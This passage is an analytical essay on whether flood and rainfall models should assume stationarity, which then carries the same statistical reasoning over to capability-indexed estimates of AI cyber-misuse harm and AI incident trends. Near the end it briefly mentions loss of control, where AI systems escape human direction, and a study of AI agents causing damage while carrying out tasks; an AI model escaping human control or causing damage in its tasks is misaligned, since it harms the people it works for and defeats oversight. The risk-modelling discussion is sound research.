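Fitted trends forecast better when the record is longer. Rootzén and colleagues found that storm frequency in the northeastern United States increased by 150% per degree, which would raise the average at this station by about 0.22 mm a year at the same rate of warming. That is still too small for a line fitted to 30 years to beat a forecast of no trend. A line fitted to 60 years needs only 0.12 mm a year, so it would do better than that forecast, provided the trend continued. The poor record of 30-year trends is therefore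 a good reason not to extend them, but a much weaker reason to reject a temperature trend estimated from a century of data at many stations.

Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis answer the objection about warming differently, by citing an experiment in which De Luca and co-workers added trends as large as those in climate scenarios to a simulator of short bursts of rain. The trends were masked over longer time steps, and a stationary model of extremes described the results adequately. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis conclude that a known driver does not by itself justify a more complicated model. This is fair, but it depends on the time scale and the size of the driver. A storm drain in a small town, for example, may fail in a burst that lasts less than an hour.

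### One average for many stations

A ranking over all stations can be right for the typical station and wrong for a minority. For example, a test might cover a hundred rain gauges or rivers, with 30 years of fitting and 30 years of forecasting. Ninety have no trend, and ten have a steep one of 0.04 standard deviations a year that continues. At the ninety, the constant model's error is 1.02 standard deviations and the line's is 1.21. At the ten, the constant model's error is 1.61 and the line's is still 1.21. Over all hundred, the constant model has the lower error, 1.09 against 1.21, but a planner who therefore used it at one of the ten would make errors a third larger than the line's.

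Luke and colleagues avoided part of this problem by examining altered watersheds separately. The ranking changed for those watersheds, but the extended trend still did not come first. This is the most useful result in these tests because it separates whether conditions have changed from whether they will keep changing. The extended trend might still have ranked first for some smaller group of rivers, such as those below a city that is still growing.

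Using the test results to pick out the minority of rivers whose fitted trends forecast well would not be a fair solution, because with 1,250 rivers, some trends will forecast well by chance. The reason for expecting a trend to continue has to come from something known before the forecast, such as building permits or a dam under construction.

### Judging a 100-year flood on a few decades

The levee in the earlier example has to withstand the 1-in-100-year flood, and held-back data contain few such floods. A correct 100-year level has a 74% chance of staying unexceeded for 30 years. If the stated level is too low and the true chance of exceeding it is 2.7% a year, as it was for that levee after fifty years of rising floods, there is still a 25% chance that no flood exceeds it in a fifty-year test. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, a tester would need to see three exceedances in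 those fifty years, which would happen only about 15% of the time.

Pooling many rivers makes it possible to measure the average rate of floods above the estimated 100-year levels quite well. If 1,250 rivers each supplied 40 held-back years, the 50,000 river-years would include about 500 floods above correct 100-year levels, though the effective number is smaller because one storm can flood many rivers. But an average rate of 1% would not show that the levels were correct for each river, since half the rivers could have a rate of 0.2% and the other half 1.8%. A rate above 1% would not show that the climate had changed either. If annual floods had a normal distribution and nothing changed, they would exceed a 100-year level estimated from fifty years of data about 1.3% of the time, because the estimate is uncertain.

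Scoring rules that focus on large events are limited by the same scarcity. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues scored their four rainfall models on the part of the distribution above the 99% point of each station's record. The weighted CRPS put all four within about 0.2% of each other and ranked the simplest, the Gumbel distribution, first. A second version of the score, designed to give stations with small and large rainfall equal importance, ranked the Gumbel distribution last by a wide margin. At very high thresholds, the differences between models were no longer statistically significant under any rule except a version of the logarithmic score.

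They also explain why no rule can remove this limit. Suppose one model is correct, and another is identical except that it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a far larger flood. Over 50 years, the data would have about a 5% chance of containing such a flood, so the two models will nearly always score almost the same, even though they may imply very different levees. Choosing between them requires assumptions about the shape of the distribution, or evidence such as traces of ancient floods.

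The tests therefore provide much more evidence about ordinary floods and rain than about the events engineers fear most. They make a strong case against extending a slope fitted to 30 to 50 years of data when predicting ordinary years. For the 1-in-100-year event, they mostly show which model better predicts more common events, and any conclusion about the rare event is extrapolated from those.

Judging models only by disasters, the events that matter most, gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. If a tester scores only the years with great floods, the model that forecast the highest floods will score best, whether or not it was right about how often they come. Proper weighted scores avoid this problem by counting every year, including the many without a great flood.

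## When a known cause justifies a changing model

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari object to trends inferred only from a flood record. They accept a nonstationary model when the modeller knows from another source what changed in the river basin and when. One of their examples is urban growth. Roofs and roads shed rain faster than fields, and maps can show how much of a basin they covered in each year of the record.

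Other rivers can show how large the effect is likely to be. Slater and colleagues cite an analysis of 280 US stream gauges, in which annual floods rose by 3.3% on average for each extra percentage point of the basin under hard surfaces. At that rate, floods would rise by about a third in a basin where hard surfaces grew from 10% to 20% of the area. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari write that a modeller without such information should treat the basin's characteristics as random and accept a stationary model with more uncertainty.

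Knowing why past floods changed is not enough to predict future floods. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari accept a nonstationary model of the future when changes are planned. If a change has already happened and will last, they prefer to "stationarize" the record, which means adjusting the old observations to represent the new conditions and then fitting a stationary model.

### Adjusting a record for a dam

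Suppose a dam opens upstream of a town thirty years into a fifty-year record. Until then, annual floods followed the Gumbel distribution used earlier, with μ = 500 and σ = 100 cubic metres per second, and the 1-in-100-year flood was 960. The reservoir stores part of each flood and releases it later, which cuts every peak by 30% and lowers the 1-in-100-year flood to 672.

If the engineer pools all fifty floods without adjusting them, the 1-in-100-year flood comes out at about 910 cubic metres per second, which is wrong for the river both before and after the dam. A straight line fitted to the floods does worse. On average, it would fall by 4.8 cubic metres per second a year and forecast a mean flood of 228 thirty years after the record ends, when the true mean is 390. It would reach zero 77 years after the record ends. The dam did reduce the floods, but only once, when it opened, and the line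 treats that drop as a continuing decline.

To stationarize the record, the engineer works through the thirty floods from before the dam:

1. Take the measured flow at each hour or day of the flood.
2. Calculate how much water the reservoir would have held back, given its size, how full it would have been and the operators' rules for releasing water.
3. Replace the recorded peak with the peak that would have reached the town.
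4. Fit a stationary distribution to the thirty adjusted peaks and the twenty measured since the dam opened.

If the adjustment is right, the fit gives 672 on average. The engineer could instead discard the first thirty years, but a fit to the remaining twenty floods has a standard error about 1.6 times as large.

The adjustment adds its own errors. If the engineer assumes that the dam removes 25% of each peak when it really removes 30%, the resulting bias in the mean flood cancels the benefit of the extra thirty years. The dam may also reduce large floods by a smaller percentage, because a reservoir that fills up early can hold back little of the remaining water. If this dam takes only 10% off the largest floods, the 1-in-100-year flood is 864, and a levee designed for 672 is far too low. Step 2 therefore treats each flood separately instead of applying one percentage to them all.

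The first three steps of this procedure depend on a deterministic account of how the river changed, and only the last step assumes stationarity. The engineer therefore needs a nonstationary model of the past before using a stationary one for the future. The result resembles the updated stationary model, which forecast best on altered watersheds in the split-sample tests, but the size of the adjustment comes from the reservoir's storage and operating rules instead of a trend fitted to the flood record.

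Slater and colleagues warn that drainage works, changes in land use and shifts in the river channel can all affect floods at once, and that hydrologists often lack data on them. Several of the studies in the Environment Agency's *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding* examined a single suspected cause without considering others. Such a study can mistake the effects of one cause for those of another, as people did when they blamed the first Aswan dam for a drop in the Nile's flow that lower rainfall had caused.

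### Why warming is a harder case

Milly and colleagues point out that hydrologists can check a dam's effect on one river against the effects of dams on other rivers, and against what later happened on the same river. They can't check the effect of greenhouse warming this way because it acts on the whole planet, there is no second planet to compare, and it is too slow and still too weak for engineers to observe its full effect before they have to build.

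The critics' second condition is validation on data not used to build the model. No forecast of strong future warming can therefore fully meet it in time. Modellers can check how well climate models reproduce the past century, but that century had much less warming than the models project for the next.

Their other condition is deduction. Thermodynamics suggests that heavy rain should increase about as fast as water vapour, as in the earlier rainfall example. This expectation does not depend on any river's flood record, so it is a much better reason to expect continued change than a fitted slope is.

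However, the rule applies to vapour and rain, not to the river flow that a levee has to hold back. Slater and colleagues found little evidence that heavier rain at higher temperatures has produced similar increases in streamflow. Warmth also dries the soil, which can then absorb more of the next storm. As a result, small floods are more likely to shrink, while rare, large floods are more likely to grow, especially in small basins. Floods from spring snowmelt may also shrink where less of the winter's precipitation falls as snow.

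An engineer who fits a line to annual floods could wrongly conclude that extreme floods are getting smaller. Most annual floods are ordinary, and if drier soils reduce them, the line will slope downwards even while the 1-in-100-year flood is rising.

Researchers can use climate models to estimate how much warming contributed to a particular event. They run a model many times under present conditions and many times without human influence, and compare how often an event of that size occurs. If it occurs in 2% of the present-day runs and 1% of the others, warming has doubled its probability. The *Rapid evidence assessment* includes three such analyses of the British floods of 2000 and 2013–14. All three concluded that greenhouse gases had probably contributed, but their uncertainty ranges included no contribution. The engineer in the dam example knows both the cause and its effect, but for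 warming only the cause is well established, not its effect on a given river.

Koutsoyiannis has since disputed that the water cycle is intensifying, for example in a 2025 report with Iliopoulou for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank. The statistical argument would hold even if this claim about the climate were wrong. The evidence against the claim includes an analysis cited by Slater and colleagues, in which extreme rainfall had increased at about two-thirds of stations worldwide, significantly more than chance would explain.

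### The trend that a test would miss

Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen (2013), in *Likelihood of societal preparedness for global change*, complained that thousands of studies had tested for trends in rivers, rainfall and other natural hazards while concentrating on the null hypothesis of no trend. These studies paid little or no attention to power, the probability that a test will detect a trend that exists. In their view, the probability of missing a real trend indicates how likely society is to be unprepared for it. Milly and colleagues drew on this work for their warning about missed trends.

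At the rainfall station described earlier, if heavy rain increases in proportion to water vapour, the yearly maximum rises by only 0.07 mm a year, against a standard deviation of 15.7 mm. With sixty years of independent data, a test at the 5% level detects this rise about 9% of the time. Even if the rise stayed steady, the test would need about 130 years of data to have a 50% chance of detecting it.

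So a test at this station has a 91% chance of finding no trend if the physics is right and a 95% chance if rainfall isn't changing at all. A planner therefore learns almost nothing about which is true when the test finds no trend. The *Rapid evidence assessment* similarly warned that, in real records, the effects of climate or land-use change on flooding might remain undetectable in some parts of the UK for many decades.

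A flood record too short to reveal a trend is also too short to estimate the trend's slope, so the argument does not support fitting a line instead. Milly and colleagues therefore wanted to add outside evidence to the record, and much of the information about the future would have to come from climate models.

### How good a projection has to be

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis warned that unreliable projections can make a design estimate worse, and Milly and colleagues replied that reliability is a matter of degree. Some algebra shows how reliable a planner needs the projections to be.

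Let D be the true change in the mean flood over the period that matters. A model that assumes no change has a squared error of D². If a projection of the change has bias b and random errors with standard deviation s, its expected squared error is b² + s². The projection is therefore better when

b² + s² < D².

Suppose a projection of the change in floods over thirty years has a bias of 30 cubic metres per second and a standard deviation of 40, which gives a typical error of 50. If floods rise by 60, the projection beats the constant model, which is wrong by 60, even though the projection's bias is half the size of the change. If floods rise by only 20, the projection's typical error is two and a half times the constant model's error. The planner doesn't know in advance which case applies.

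One option is to use only part of the projected change. Suppose that across many rivers the true changes average zero with a standard deviation of 60 cubic metres per second, and that the projections are unbiased, with errors independent of the true changes. The best fraction to use is then 60²/(60² + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the projection errors. The table compares the typical errors in the same units.

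| Typical error of the projection (s) | Assume no change | Use the full projection | Best weight | Use the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 80% | 27 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 50% | 42 |
| 120 | 60 | 120 | 20% | 54 |

Even when a projection's errors are twice as large as the typical change, planning for a fifth of the change it projects is slightly better than ignoring the projection. This supports Milly and colleagues' view that imperfect models are still worth using.

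But the calculation requires knowing s. If a planner believes s is 30 and so gives the projection 80% weight, but s is actually 120, the typical error is 97, much worse than assuming no change. The spread between climate models is a poor guide to s because the models can share the same mistakes, and Milly and colleagues themselves refer to the models' "collective bias". The critics' strongest point is that nobody yet has a good measure of how wrong the projections are for floods on a particular river. That is a reason to give the projections a small weight, but the right weight is zero only if they contain no information about the change.

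Milly and colleagues propose measuring the errors in climate models by running them with the historical rise in greenhouse gases and comparing the results with accurate river records. The comparison should cover the variance, persistence and trend-like swings of river flow as well as its average. A model with too little natural persistence, for instance, would make a temporary swing look like an effect of warming.

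The time horizon matters too. Slater and colleagues cite simulations in which natural variability dominates projected trends in surface temperature over the next 15 to 30 years. If the same holds for floods, a projection will help less with a storm drain due for replacement in twenty years than with a dam meant to last a century.

### Who pays for each mistake

The levee example can show when the choice of model would change what gets built. Suppose a town can build for 960 cubic metres per second or pay more to build for 1,060. The expected number of floods that overtop the levee over fifty years is as follows.

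| | Levee built for 960 | Levee built for 1,060 | Overtoppings avoided by building higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods do not change | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Floods rise by 2 a year | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

The higher levee pays for itself if its extra cost is less than the damage it is expected to prevent. If raising the levee costs a fifth as much as one overtopping would, it is worth doing even if floods never change. If it costs 70% as much, it isn't worth doing even if they rise. The trend affects the decision only when the cost is between 32% and 54% of the damage. (These figures ignore interest and treat every overtopping as equally harmful.)

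Planners need comparisons of stationary and nonstationary models more than they need a verdict on stationarity, but few are available. The Environment Agency's reviewers asked how much the choice of model changes the outcome of a flood risk analysis and found little evidence to answer the question.

The two mistakes may also harm different people. A levee that is too low harms the people behind it, while one that is too high uses money that could have protected another town. A national agency might reasonably weigh these losses differently from the people behind the levee, and a forecast cannot resolve that disagreement.

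Engineers can also avoid relying on a single forecast by stress-testing their designs. In the tests Slater and colleagues describe, engineers work with decision-makers to find out which changes in rainfall or flow would make a design fail, then ask whether changes that large are plausible. They still need climate projections, but the projections only have to be good enough to show whether a dangerous change is possible.

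### Common ground and current practice

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. In a 2015 conference abstract, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari wrote that there is no doubt the climate is changing. Milly and colleagues called it "far-fetched" to design from one or more climate projections alone. Both sides want long records, as well as methods that connect physical models with statistics.

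In their 2014 abstract on the risks of dismissing stationarity, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari also accepted that a stationary analysis could include deterministic predictions "whenever these prove to be reliable". The remaining dispute is about what planners should do when predictions have not yet proved reliable.

Slater and colleagues partly supported each side in their 2021 review. They wrote that it is widely accepted that engineers can no longer assume stationarity for long-lived structures, but that nobody should infer nonstationarity from data alone or presume it everywhere because of climate change.

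The procedure they recommend for finding the causes of change suits this caution better than the concern about missed trends. The analyst first compares a stationary model with one that varies over time, and goes no further if the stationary model fits better. At the rainfall station above, the analysis would usually stop there, before anyone had considered what physics leads us to expect.

Serinaldi and Kilsby had taken a stricter position in a 2018 paper with Federico Lombardo. They argued that a trend test cannot establish nonstationarity unless the analyst already has information about the underlying process, so its result cannot justify a nonstationary flood model.

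The Environment Agency's reviewers started with 9,749 articles and based their findings on the 144 that were sufficiently relevant and robust. They found broad though not universal agreement that heavy rainfall and river floods in the UK are increasing, and suggested reconsidering the stationary methods used for both. But many British gauges date from the 1960s and 1970s, when floods were relatively rare, so a rise since then may partly reflect the starting date. Some of the studies that found no increase used historical evidence spanning several centuries.

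In a follow-up, *Recommendations for future research and practice on non-stationarity in UK flooding*, Luxford and Faulkner (2020) reviewed official guidance and consulted practitioners in the United States, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland. Apart from allowances for sea-level rise, the only example they found of nonstationary flood models in practical use was in Switzerland.

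The others mostly fit a stationary model and adjust either the data or the resulting estimate. When Australian engineers find that a change in land use has shifted a river's floods, they usually correct or remove the affected years, which is close to stationarizing. Canadian guidance suggests that multiplying a stationary estimate by a "reasonable but conservative factor" may be more cost-effective than a nonstationary analysis. The US national guidelines call the treatment of long trends "a seriously unresolved problem" and recommend investigating the trends' physical causes.

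Adding an allowance for climate change to a stationary estimate has long been normal in the UK as well. It partly satisfies both sides, because the spread of flood sizes comes from the past record and the change comes from climate projections. But Luxford and Faulkner recommended that researchers combine the two, since an analyst who estimates the past trend from floods and the future trend from climate models may get trends that are inconsistent with each other.

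In Switzerland, the Federal Office for the Environment fits several models to each long flood record. Some are stationary, some have a straight or curved trend, and some have a sudden step to represent an event such as dam construction. Engineers choose between them based on how well they fit and whether they make hydrological sense. The official guide warns that a trend may not continue, and advises looking into the site's history, because an engineer who knows what caused a past change may be able to estimate what will happen next.

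## AI risk models that depend on capability

Swiss and Australian engineers look for the cause of a change in floods before they decide how to model it. Some researchers who estimate harm from AI do something similar by making harm depend on what AI systems can do instead of on the date. A capability index is a number that summarises how capable AI systems are at a given time, such as a benchmark score. A capability-indexed risk model makes the rate or severity of harm a function of that number. One simple form is

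log λ(t) = a + b C(t),

where λ(t) is the expected number of incidents in period t, C(t) is the capability index and the logarithm is natural. The parameter a sets the overall level. Each extra point on the index multiplies the rate by exp(b), so if b is 0.1, a ten-point rise multiplies it by 2.7. The index is a covariate, like the urban share of a river basin in a flood model.

If the capability index rises by g points a year, the equation becomes a straight line in time with slope bg. A record from such a period cannot separate the effect of capability from that of anything else that grew steadily. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the Stanford AI Index's counts of documented incidents as 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Growth at a constant percentage rate from the first figure to the last would give 232 for 2024, so a steadily rising capability index fits these counts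 closely, as would any other cause that grew steadily.

One such cause is the amount of AI use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and found that use was rising much faster. If use tripled and incidents grew by 56% every year, for example, incidents per use would fall by almost half each year, so b would be positive for the count and negative for the rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) accounts for use by converting counts into rates with a measure of exposure, such as the miles autonomous cars drive in California. Counts can also change because people report incidents more often or sooner.

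### From a hacking benchmark to a dollar figure

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and attach precautions to each. They do not estimate how much harm a model at a threshold would cause. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have tried to estimate this harm for cyberattacks.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) began with one step of one attack, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware against a large US company. As their index of AI capability, they used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed if each puzzle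 were the hardest its AI could solve. They told the experts that the group's chance of success without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two of them because of a misunderstanding. The other five had worked in two separate groups, which disagreed. For the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three experts in one group gave an average of 58%, and both experts in the other said 33%. The first group thought AI would supply the technical skill that many criminals lack, while the second thought real malware development is much messier than solving puzzles.

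In the simple form, let the index be 0 without AI and 1 for an AI that can solve the fourth puzzle. Then b, for the chance of success, is log(58/25) = 0.84 according to one group and log(33/25) = 0.28 according to the other. Murray and colleagues concluded that adding puzzles would not help, because the experts disagreed about what the puzzles mean for real attacks. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their answer each time because they saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, so part of the slope may come from that order.

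Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine kinds of attack. They calculate yearly damage as

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Their worked example is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals steal a company's data, encrypt its files and demand payment. They assume that without AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attacks a year. An attack has to succeed at nine steps, from breaking in to encrypting the files, and the best guesses for the probabilities of those steps multiply to 6.4%. Based on surveys by the security company Sophos, they estimate that each successful attack does about $0.8 million in damage, mostly recovery costs. Multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage per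 success gives $102 million a year.

To add AI, Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of benchmark performance, with a range for every estimate. This took so much work that they asked human experts only about the ransomware example. For the other eight attacks, they asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in the role of five different experts.

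They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware example. The table gives each quantity's most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
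| Damage per year | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

Because the distributions are skewed, the most likely values do not multiply to the most likely damage, and they are not comparable with the $102 million calculated without AI. Better AI multiplies the most likely damage by 1.9, but at either level of AI the upper end of the range is around 100 to 200 times the lower end. The human experts predicted much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

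Other groups have since built related models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, the probability diagrams that also underlie the SaferAI models. In July 2026, John Halstead and Luca Righetti published *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* for GovAI, a research organisation. They asked experts how likely an attack by a worm (malware that spreads by itself) causing at least $10 billion in damage was in 2026, and how likely it would be if AI that helps to build worms were widely available. The median estimate was about three times as high in the second case. This is a capability-indexed model with only two index values, and the tripling gives a b of about log 3 = 1.1. Expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

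### Where the link comes from

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari want the function that drives a nonstationary model to come from outside the record. Part of the SaferAI model meets this condition. Yearly damage equals the number of attacks times the success rate times the damage per success by arithmetic, and an attack fails if any necessary step fails. But the arithmetic does not determine how much each factor changes when a benchmark score rises. Murray and colleagues write that there is "no objectively verifiable data" linking a benchmark score to an increase in any factor, so they rely on expert judgement.

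Their value of b is therefore neither deduced nor fitted to a record, so the hydrologists' main complaint, that a slope from a short record may be an accident of that record, does not apply to it. The complaint does apply to *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), which takes monthly incident counts from 2018 to October 2024 and projects them forward without using a measure of capability. Its worst case exceeds 2,500 incidents a month by 2030, and its best case, with strong regulation, falls below the current level.

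Expert judgement is one kind of outside evidence that Milly and colleagues wanted to combine with river records. The flood arithmetic showed that such evidence improves a forecast if its bias is small enough, but nobody knows how biased these estimates are. AI risk models also have no law linking benchmark scores to harm, whereas hydrologists have one linking heavy rain to temperature.

Even the sign of b can be in doubt. For two of the nine attacks, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI of October 2025 lowered the risk, because attackers would lose time to unreliable tools. Murray and colleagues think this result came partly from how the language model narrowed its ranges. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested how often AI agents cause damage while carrying out tasks, and found that more capable models caused damage on fewer of its 20 tasks. Those models also differed in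 their training, so the comparison does not prove that capability itself made them safer. A model that makes fewer mistakes may also be more useful to a criminal, so b could be negative for accidents and positive for attacks, and an index that counts both would mix opposite effects.

The evidence is thinner for loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to determine how today's capabilities would scale to that risk.

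### Checking the link against later harm

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari also require a check on data that played no part in building the model. Neither the SaferAI models nor GovAI's worm model has passed one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that scarce data on harm from AI make their models hard to validate. They argue that numbers at least make a failure visible. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no effect, researchers can review the model.

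A tenfold error might be detectable in the available figures, but the rise in the ransomware example is only 1.9-fold, and the figures vary by about that much from year to year. The average ransom payment, for example, rose 2.6-fold in a single year. In Sophos's surveys, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack was $1.8 million in 2023, about $2.8 million in 2024 and $1.5 million in 2025. AI systems became more capable throughout that period, so something else must have caused the fall in 2025.

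Murray and colleagues did make some checks. Their estimate without AI implies that each criminal group receives about $2.1 million a year in ransom. Across all the people they assume to be in the business, that comes to about $600 million, fairly close to the $813 million that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024. But Chainalysis was also one of the sources for their assumption that 30% of victims pay. The check also covers only the level of damage without AI, which corresponds to a in the simple form, so it gives no information about b.

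They also compared the simulated experts with the human ones, which could show whether the two agreed but not whether either was right. Their probabilities agreed to within 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of criminal groups, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower.

A better test would keep the published estimates fixed, wait for benchmark scores to rise, and compare the predicted damage with what happens. The SaferAI models suit this test because Murray and colleagues published the numbers in December 2025 and cannot adjust them to later events. A wrong prediction would still be hard to interpret, because the models assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the best AI and that defenders do not respond. If damage did not rise, b might be too high, or safeguards and better defences might have worked.

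### An invented forecast from ten incidents

A modeller who wants to avoid expert judgement could estimate b from a record of incidents. The invented numbers below illustrate what that would involve.

Suppose an agency counts severe AI incidents for eight quarters and fits a model that treats them as independent. The estimated logarithm of the rate rises by 0.25 a quarter, with a standard error of 0.15, which is about what ten incidents in total would give. If the growth continues for another eight quarters, the rate will be exp(8 × 0.25) ≈ 7.4 times the present one.

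The 95% range for the slope runs from −0.04 to 0.54. Multiplying by eight and taking the exponential gives a rate between 0.7 and 78 times the present one, so the ten incidents are consistent with either a fall or a very large rise. This range includes only the uncertainty in the slope, not the uncertainty in the present rate, the chance that growth will stop, or, for a model based on capability, the uncertainty in the future index.

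The estimated slope is 1.7 standard errors above zero, so it would fail a significance test. By the threshold derived for floods, extending it would still predict better than assuming no growth if the true slope is close to the estimate. But an error in b multiplies the rate, whereas an error in a flood trend adds or subtracts cubic metres per second. The central forecast is 7.4, but if errors in the slope are normally distributed, the average over all possible slopes is 15. With a standard error of 0.30, the central forecast would stay the same and the average would be about 130. A planner who budgets for average harm would then be responding mostly to extreme slopes that ten incidents can barely rule out.

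To narrow the range to a factor of two either way, the agency would need about 120 severe incidents in the same eight quarters. The public AI Incident Database had 1,200 incidents by October 2025, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that it includes alleged harms and near misses. A slope estimated from mostly minor incidents could be precise but wrong for severe ones, just as drier soils can shrink ordinary floods while the largest floods grow.

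For the worst cases, there may be no past events to count. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a study by Matthew van der Merwe of cyberattacks that could black out 100 million Americans for about a week. Such a blackout would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. Because nothing like it has happened, the slope b can't be estimated from the record and has to come entirely from assumptions.

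### Clusters that look like growth

If one AI incident makes others more likely, a modeller could mistake a cluster of incidents for a trend, as can happen with persistent river flows. For example, criminals might copy a successful attack, or a faulty system might fail for many customers in the same month.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) models cyberattacks as a Hawkes process, in which each attack raises the probability of further attacks. Suppose each incident in the invented example directly triggers an average of 0.5 more within a few weeks. Clusters then contain two incidents on average, and the quarterly counts have four times the variance of independent incidents. The standard error of the slope doubles to 0.30, and the 95% range for the rate eight quarters ahead becomes 0.07 to about 800 times the present rate.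 If the underlying rate were constant, an estimated slope of 0.25 or more would occur about 20% of the time, compared with 5% for independent incidents.

Nobody appears to have tested AI incident records for long-term persistence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary cyberattacks. *Cross-Layered Distributed Data-driven Framework For Enhanced Smart Grid Cyber-Physical Security* (2021) cites earlier work that found long-range dependence, another name for long-term persistence, in 80% of attack series on whole networks and 70% of those on single victims. *Predicting Cyber Attack Rates with Extreme Values* (2016) forecasts attack rates with a model that allows for this dependence, much as Koutsoyiannis would for a river.

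Security researchers face the same ambiguity as hydrologists. *Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks* (2016), a study of attacks on decoy computers, warns that a slow trend or a sudden change in the average can produce spurious long-range dependence. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) examined alerts from software that detects intrusions. A Hawkes process, in which events cluster because each one makes others more likely, best fitted a 1% sample of the alerts, but the full data looked more like independent events whose rate changed smoothly over time.

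Analysts could test AI incidents for long-term persistence with a method that *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) applies to financial market data. They would count events in windows of equal length, divide the variance of the counts by their mean, and repeat this for longer and longer windows. For independent events at a constant rate, the ratio stays at 1. With long-term persistence, it grows as the window length to the power 2H − 1, where H is the Hurst coefficient. The market data gave H = 0.74, which fell to 0.50 when the gaps between events were shuffled into random order.

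This method would not settle the question for AI, because growth in the rate also makes the ratio increase with window length. For the three yearly counts in the Stanford AI Index, the variance is about 46 times the mean, which could come from growth, clustering or both. Shuffling the gaps removes a trend as well as persistence, so it cannot distinguish them either. Estimates of H were unreliable even with 200 values, and a quarterly record of AI incidents would take fifty years to reach that length.

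### What to hold constant

Critics of fitted trends would ask what a stationary model would forecast instead. For AI incidents, a modeller could hold three different things constant.

One option is to assume a constant rate equal to the average over the whole record, which in the invented example is about half the present rate. This makes sense if the eight quarters come from a process with a stable long-run mean, but it is hard to see what that mean would be for AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55–60% later that year. A two-year average therefore includes incidents from systems that people may have stopped using. AI also has no record like the Nilometer's to show that its highs and lows are temporary.

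Alternatively, the modeller can use the updated stationary model and hold the present rate fixed. That suits a watershed that is no longer being altered, but AI systems keep changing, and people keep finding new uses for them. If the rate really grows by 0.25 a quarter on the logarithmic scale, a fixed rate is 22% too low after three months and 63% too low after a year. Estimates of change can become outdated just as quickly. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

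The modeller can also hold the link constant, keeping a and b fixed while the index changes. This approach, which Murray and colleagues use, responds as soon as a more capable system appears and still uses older incidents, but it needs a forecast of the index. Suppose the index in the example is the logarithm of task length, and the modeller expected task length to double every 8 months. If it actually doubles every 4.7 months, the forecast rate eight quarters ahead rises from 7.4 to 30 times the present rate, with no change in b.

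The link can also change. An AI that solves every puzzle in a benchmark gets the same score as one that could solve much harder puzzles, so the index stops rising while capability continues to grow. Better defences could reduce b, and more profitable attacks could increase it by attracting more criminals. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a model of cyber harm with several placeholder parameters, treats the extra attacks due to AI as a fraction of the existing number. It notes that if AI systems attack autonomously, the number of attacks may depend on AI capability instead of the number of criminals. A link estimated before that change would no longer apply.

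The table shows how large the error from each choice would be in the invented example. The constant link assumes that the index keeps rising as it did during the record.

| What the rate does over the next eight quarters | Average rate of the record | Present rate held fixed | Constant link, rising index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing, to 7.4 times the present rate | 15 times too low | 7.4 times too low | Correct |
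| Stays at the present rate | 2 times too low | Correct | 7.4 times too high |
| Falls by half | About correct | 2 times too high | 15 times too high |

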